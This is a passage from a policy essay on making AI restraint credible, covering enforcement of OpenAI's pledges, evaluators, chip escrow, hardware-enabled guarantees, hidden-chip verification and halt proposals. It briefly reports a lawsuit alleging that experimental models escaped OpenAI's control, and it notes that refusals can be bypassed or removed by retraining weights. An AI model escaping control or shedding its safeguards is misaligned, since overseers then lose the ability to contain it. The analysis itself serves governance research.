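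Competition law is less of a problem for this pledge because a company can make it alone, and even a joint pledge would not fix prices or limit output.

### What an attorney general can enforce

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can go to court if OpenAI breaks the 2025 conditions. OpenAI must meet them regularly and give 21 days' notice before its foundation consents to certain changes in the foundation's rights. A judge could order OpenAI to comply, and disobeying a court order is far more serious than disappointing a rival. But the rival cannot bring the case itself. It would have to hope that a state official would force OpenAI, a large local employer, to abandon its business for a competitor's benefit, under a clause that leaves most of the judgement to OpenAI.

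California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. The two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, and neither is for breach of the restructuring conditions. No court had ruled when the report appeared. In *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major lab had found.

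If the first claim succeeds, a state might argue that a company misleads the public by leaving a pledge to rivals on its website after deciding not to honour it. The state would need evidence of that decision, such as internal messages. The possible penalties are modest for a company of OpenAI's size. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two named defendants, so 200,000 proven violations by each would bring only $1 billion. The foundation's 26 per cent stake alone is worth close to $200 billion. The court orders and surrender of profits that California also seeks could hurt OpenAI more.

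Companies may respond to enforcement by promising less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules, and the company can face penalties in California if it doesn't follow the framework. Not For Private Gain found it weaker than OpenAI's older, voluntary framework. For example, the older one provides for work with outside testers, whereas under the new one OpenAI "may" seek their input. A stop-and-assist clause might be narrowed in the same way if it were rewritten so that a court could enforce it. But if rivals believed the narrower promise, it could still be worth more than a broad one they ignored.

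An attorney general also cannot simply exempt a deal between competitors from federal competition law. A state can shield private conduct from that law only by adopting a clear policy and actively supervising the companies acting under that policy.

### What evaluators could add

Outside evaluators can show whether a company is keeping a promise but cannot force it to. SE Gyges objects that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its government supervisor. A company that expelled its evaluators would mainly hurt its reputation, and perhaps its relationships with customers or insurers who had relied on their reports.

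That may be enough for some purposes. Two developers that would each slow down if the other did are in a trust dilemma, and they need evidence that the other is slowing down more than they need a way to punish it. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in principle it could tell each whether the other was keeping to a common limit on training. If one company suddenly refused to let evaluators in, that would warn the other while it could still speed up again.

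Competitors can break the law by exchanging sensitive plans through a third party, so METR could safely report little more than whether each company had stayed within the limit. Setting the limit would be harder. If the companies agreed on one themselves, they would face the same objection as the engineers in 1978, however well METR checked compliance. A government could avoid that objection by imposing the limit on all of them.

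## Ways to make a state's promise of AI restraint believable

A government can hold AI companies to a common limit, but no higher authority could make a government keep its promises once it had a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest therefore look for steps the United States could take before then. They focus on the government rather than the companies building the technology because the government could buy what it needs from them, and foreign rivals may not distinguish between the two. For example, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers linked its abilities to American state power.

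All these steps have to overcome the power shift and type shift problems. The power shift makes it hard to set a large enough penalty. A $1 trillion forfeit would equal about 12 days' output for a country that produces $30 trillion a year. If AI made its economy ten times larger, the same forfeit would equal just over one day's output.

Type shift makes it hard for a rival to know who will be in charge and what they will want. Nobody in government has ever held a decisive advantage, so the rival has no past conduct to judge by and may assume the worst. The two problems also make each other worse, because the penalty for breaking the promise has to restrain the most aggressive government that might be in office when the advantage arrives.

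### Talks, appointments and model specifications

Private diplomatic assurances do nothing about power shift, since an aggressive government can give them as easily as a restrained one. Regular talks are more useful against type shift. They let a rival notice when American aims are changing, and let the United States find out whether anyone believes its promise. But Patell and Guest warn that a government may not discover that its assurances have failed until it has no time to add anything stronger.

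The president could also appoint people with a record of respecting other states' sovereignty, especially to posts that oversee secret weapons. But a rival may know little about these officials, and the next president can replace them.

A more unusual idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI systems should behave. The United States has already promised such respect in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 statement with China. Developers would train their systems to follow the same principle and so refuse to help plan the destruction of another state. The government could require a public procedure for changing the specification, an audit whenever anyone removed the principle, and tight limits on access to any version without it. New leaders could still change course, but doing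 so would be slower and harder to hide.

A refusal would solve the power shift problem only if it held when the government most wanted the system's help. Developers cannot yet guarantee this. Users often find ways around refusals, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. A rival would therefore have to keep checking the copies the government was using. Even a system that refused to design a weapon could make scientific discoveries that people then used to build one.

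The guarantee would also have to carry over to the next generation of AI. Patell and Guest consider a system that refuses to help build any successor without the same guarantee. This could prevent a new government from quietly training a more obedient system, but it would also make mistakes in the system's goals harder to correct and could make bad principles permanent.

### Congress, first strikes and secret programmes

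Patell and Guest use "first strike" for any attack meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation, with or without nuclear weapons. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often started limited operations without asking it. The War Powers Resolution requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours and, unless it approves, to stop within 60 days. Government lawyers have found ways around these limits by arguing that the 2011 bombing of Libya, which Pauly regards as a broken assurance, did not amount to "hostilities", and that the 2018 strikes on Syria were not war in the constitutional sense.

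A first strike with AI-designed weapons could be over long before the 60 days ran out. Congress could require its approval, or at least consultation, before any first strike, but the wording would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than a week. An automated attack that took an afternoon would have met neither condition.

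The president can also get around Congress through covert action. The president must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert operation before it begins. In "extraordinary circumstances" the president can tell only eight senior members, and can also skip advance notice and inform the committees later "in a timely fashion". After 180 days, the president can keep the operation from the full committees by stating that the circumstances still apply. Patell and Guest suggest replacing "timely" with a fixed deadline, ending the president's option to extend the secrecy after 180 days, and informing more committees when an operation might involve force.

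The Defense Department might hide the most worrying new weapons in Special Access Programs, its system for its most sensitive secrets. For some of these programs, the defense secretary can limit reports to the chair, the senior opposition member and two staff members of each relevant congressional committee. Congress could forbid such limits for weapons derived from AI. The department could also declare that it would use these weapons only in response to aggression.

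These reforms address type shift better than power shift. A law outlasts the president who signed it, and an attempt to repeal it would warn rivals. But a president about to win permanent dominance might accept a fight with Congress, or Congress might approve a strike. A rival can read the statute, but members of Congress who learn of a secret programme cannot tell a foreign government about it. New rules for AI-derived weapons could also alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were close.

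### Chips held abroad

The United States could place something valuable in escrow with an independent third party, which would return it only if the United States kept its promise. The asset would still have to be worth as much as the United States would gain from dominance, but the loss, unlike damage to its reputation, would not depend on whether voters or allies cared about the broken promise.

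If the holder returned the asset on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until the day after to break its promise. To avoid this, Patell and Guest propose putting AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control and letting Americans use them remotely. The United States would benefit from the chips without ever getting them back, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Alternatively, the host could return the assets some years after American AI had passed an agreed milestone, which would give rivals time to catch up.

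The share of US AI chips at risk would still shrink as the United States built more at home. If half its chips were abroad and it then increased its domestic stock ninefold, the share at risk would fall to a tenth. The amount in escrow could rise with the economy, but a government that meant to break its promise would first stop adding to it. Patell and Guest also mention depositing historical treasures, because AI could not produce more of them. But leaders willing to destroy another country seem unlikely to hold back to protect those treasures.

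A state with overwhelming power might also take its assets back by force. This would be harder if the host could destroy them immediately, because the attacker would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. Both sides would need to trust the host. China would doubt that an American ally would destroy American chips, and the United States would fear that a less friendly host might seize them during an unrelated dispute. China would also need to know how many chips the United States had elsewhere, including any it had hidden.

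### Weapons that fire only in defence

With a foreclosure guarantee, the leader makes itself unable to attack, so the penalty no longer has to match the prize. The engineer Eric Drexler described one version in 1987, a weapon he called an active shield. It could fire only after its sensors detected an attack.

A rival would have to confirm that the weapons were restricted as promised, that their owner could not remove the restriction, and that they made up most of the owner's arsenal. It would also have to watch for unrestricted replacements. Governments already put electronic locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use, so locking a weapon is possible. But those governments control the locks on their own weapons, and a lock that made this promise believable would have to restrain the government that owns the weapon.

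An active shield also has to recognise an attack. Its owner might fake an attack to unlock the weapons, while an enemy might disguise a real one to keep them locked. When the two sides negotiated how the shield would test for an attack, each would have reason to propose a test it secretly knew how to fool. A simpler rule, such as requiring missiles to disable themselves on entering the rival's airspace, would be easier to agree on and check. But it would also prevent the missiles from retaliating against targets there, so their owner might reject it.

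Even purely defensive weapons can frighten a rival, as American plans for missile defence frightened Soviet leaders in the 1980s. Active shields could frighten rivals too, unless the agreement also limited the leading state's other weapons.

### Automatic penalties

A third mechanism would lock or destroy some of the leader's own key assets if it launched a first strike. In Patell and Guest's example, a switch cuts the power to important military data centres. They compare this to the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran. The penalty would apply automatically, without the leader having to choose it, so it might survive a change of government.

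The penalty would need a trigger that neither side could manipulate. The leader could try to hide its attack, while an enemy could forge evidence of one to disable the leader's defences. The trigger could also go off by mistake, and even a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year adds up to a chance of about 18 per cent over 20 years. An emergency override would reduce the danger but might let an aggressive government cancel its own punishment.

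A new government could also build replacement systems without the switch. Patell and Guest suggest that evidence of such construction could trigger the penalty, but someone would still have to detect it. They think the United States is very unlikely to give up this much sovereignty today and are not sure that it should. They argue for studying escrow, active shields and automatic penalties because war might one day seem likely enough to make drastic measures worthwhile.

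### Guarantees built into AI chips

Some of these promises would be easier to check if AI chips could report what they were doing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a device proposed for this purpose. A second processor, inside a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip, would monitor the chip's work. It could issue signed statements, for example that nobody had trained a model above a certain size, without revealing the model. It could also block computations that broke an agreed rule.

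Aarne and Petrie distinguish two promises that such chips might support. With a *balance of power guarantee*, the leader promises not to get too far ahead. With a *sovereignty guarantee*, it may get ahead but promises not to threaten its rivals' independence. They describe several ways to preserve a balance:

| Method | How it would work | What could still upset the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Limit training | Chips report or block training runs above an agreed size | One side's better algorithms get more from the same computing power |
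| Limit total computing power | Inspectors track chips from the factory to the data centre | One side still uses its chips more efficiently |
| Share leading models | Each side runs copies on secure chips in its own country | The side with more chips can run more copies |
| Give each side a veto | Each side's chips need regular licences from the other | One side uses the veto to extract unrelated concessions |

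Sharing models in this way could improve on the offers the United States made to the Soviet Union. The rival could use its copy privately, and the leader could not take it back. But the chips would stop the rival from extracting the weights or removing the model's safeguards, so the leader would risk less by sharing.

A leading state would prefer a sovereignty guarantee, which lets it keep most of the gains from its lead. For example, it might promise not to build anything that could defeat other countries' nuclear deterrents. Inspectors could look for known threats such as missile defences, but new threats might come from almost any field of research. Aarne and Petrie also imagine military drones that refuse to take part in offensive actions, in a way that rivals could verify. They count this idea among their most speculative.

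A shift in power affects which promise a state chooses as well as whether the promise can be enforced. If a lagging state accepts a sovereignty guarantee and the leader later discovers an unforeseen weapon, the lagging state may be too weak to demand new terms. Aarne and Petrie think the lagging state may prefer to use its remaining military and economic leverage early to press for a balance of power.

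Chips that enforced rules could also address type shift. If they accepted new rules only with cryptographic signatures from all the main parties, a new American president could not rewrite the rules alone. However, one country might secretly find a way to remove the restrictions on its own chips, then refuse to sign any change that would lift them for everyone else. If the chips only reported their activity, either side could abandon the agreement at any time, but the other could respond immediately. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable, as long as the chips exposed violations quickly.

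In a simple model of two states, they find that even a 10 per cent perceived chance that a race would end in catastrophe could be enough to keep both from breaking an agreement. They assume that each state values winning only about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance, and that the first to break the agreement wins no more than 75 per cent of the time. The result depends heavily on the value of winning. If the balance is worth 100 and defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, the perceived chance of catastrophe has to be at least 11 per cent to deter a breach when winning is worth 150, and at least 56 per cent when winning is worth 300. An agreement that would survive a contest for a moderate lead might therefore fail in a contest for permanent dominance.

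Each country would also have to trust chips that others had designed or made. Cryptographers have long suspected that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. The two sides could design a new device together, or each could supply a processor for a device that shuts down if the processors' results differ. If inspectors closely examined one finished chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, but about a 10 per cent chance with a batch of 100. A single compromised chip might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

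None of this exists yet in a form rival governments could trust. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 estimate that the technology might need several more years of development. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could spread relatively quickly, but warn that existing commercial security chips would often be too weak for agreements between hostile states. If one state gained a decisive advantage soon, it would have to rely on inspectors and older equipment.

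### Finding undisclosed systems

A secure chip cannot show what is running on other chips. To trust a foreclosure guarantee, a rival would have to know both that the leader's declared systems were safe and that it had no dangerous undeclared ones. The second is harder to prove because it depends on what inspectors have not seen.

Current work on verification combines several kinds of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers checks built into chips, checks on the equipment around them, and information from people who work with them. The methods include monitoring network traffic, rerunning part of a declared computation, and running whistleblower programmes. Most of these methods are for declared data centres.

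Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of verification. They think inspectors could control the chips in known facilities, if necessary by cutting off the power. Tracking new chips also looks feasible for now because a few companies dominate the supply chain. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. But chips hidden before the agreement began would escape both controls.

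The world already has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, and attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. It identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. Governments with access to sales records, informants and intelligence could find more.

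Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A country that hid about 200,000 chips, 1 per cent of the world's stock, could split them between roughly 20 sites of that size or many smaller ones. As developers learn to do more with fewer chips, important sites will become harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images could reveal computers hidden on the seabed. It starts from the premise that nobody yet knows whether such sites could work at the scale needed to train a leading model.

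Even small hidden sites could undermine a promise of restraint. Once a powerful model exists, adapting it or running some copies takes far fewer chips than training it, so a leader could keep its declared systems within the rules while using a secret copy for weapons work. Restrictions on research could help by slowing the progress that lets developers do more with fewer chips, though inspectors would then have to monitor people and ideas as well as machines. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify such restrictions, including some for finding covert projects.

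### Balance, resilience or a halt

Other strategies try to prevent any state from gaining so large an advantage that only its own promise would restrain it. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that pursues it. If the threat worked, a lagging state would not have to trust the leader's intentions.

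In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay published in February 2026, Mazarr objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He adds that each would struggle to judge when the other was close enough to superintelligence to justify an attack. He proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, which would also require restraint from the side that is behind.

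Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to work. He would support them with better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and AI facilities that could survive an attack. Each side would also keep the ability to retaliate. This could help with both power shift and type shift, since retaliation would hurt the leading state whatever it had promised and whoever was in office. But an AI programme that can survive an attack may look more threatening to a rival that fears what the programme will produce. The protection would reassure both sides only if each could also survive what the other's AI made possible.

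His case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and at different times in different fields. Rivals would then have many chances to see how the leader used each new capability. If progress came in a sudden leap, a lagging state that had kept its promise not to attack might miss its last opportunity to stop the leader.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also written for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) put even more weight on survival. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever course AI development takes. These measures would protect the United States if a rival took the lead, but would do less to reassure a rival that feared American power.

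*AI and Grand Strategy*, an essay by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recommends "restraint" in a different sense, meaning fewer military commitments abroad and more emphasis on trade and investment at home. They argue that China's pursuit of AI leadership does not threaten the existence of the United States, because nuclear weapons already protect it. A government that believed this would have less reason to seek dominance. But they also expect AI to let the United States keep its combat power with fewer people and less money, so a later government would still have the means to abandon restraint.

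States could avoid much of the power shift problem by not building superintelligence. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that governments should first build the capacity to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, and then use it. A state that broke an agreement to stop would still face rivals of roughly equal strength, so ordinary penalties could hurt it. New leaders might want to resume development, but if inspectors noticed, other countries would still have time to respond.

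Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under a halt and high if the United States races for control of AI. These ratings are their own judgements, and they favour a halt mainly because they expect superintelligence to escape human control. They admit that a halt would be difficult to arrange, would delay the benefits of AI and would not be a complete strategy. It might also have to last for decades, while better algorithms made violations easier to hide. A leading state may find a sovereignty guarantee easier to accept than a halt because it could continue development, but its rivals would then depend on how it behaved after winning.

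### The danger of being able to promise

Patell and Guest argue that restraint would serve the United States by making a disastrous war less likely, though some Americans might object that reassuring an adversary is an undeserved concession. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance with the Soviet Union stable instead of trying to improve its chances of winning a war.

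A harder objection is that a state able to bind itself may face demands for promises it should not make. Today a rival gains little by demanding a permanent American promise, because it could not rely on one. If the United States could make such a promise binding, the rival could threaten war to get it. The United States might then do best to accept any binding promise that would harm it less than war, including one that had nothing to do with the rival's survival.

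Patell and Guest suggest concentrating on mechanisms suited to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. This favours narrow mechanisms over general ones. A missile that cannot enter Chinese airspace secures one specific promise, while chips held abroad could equally secure a promise about Taiwan or one about trade. General mechanisms are attractive because a government can increase the amount at stake as its power grows, but this flexibility would also let a rival ask for more.
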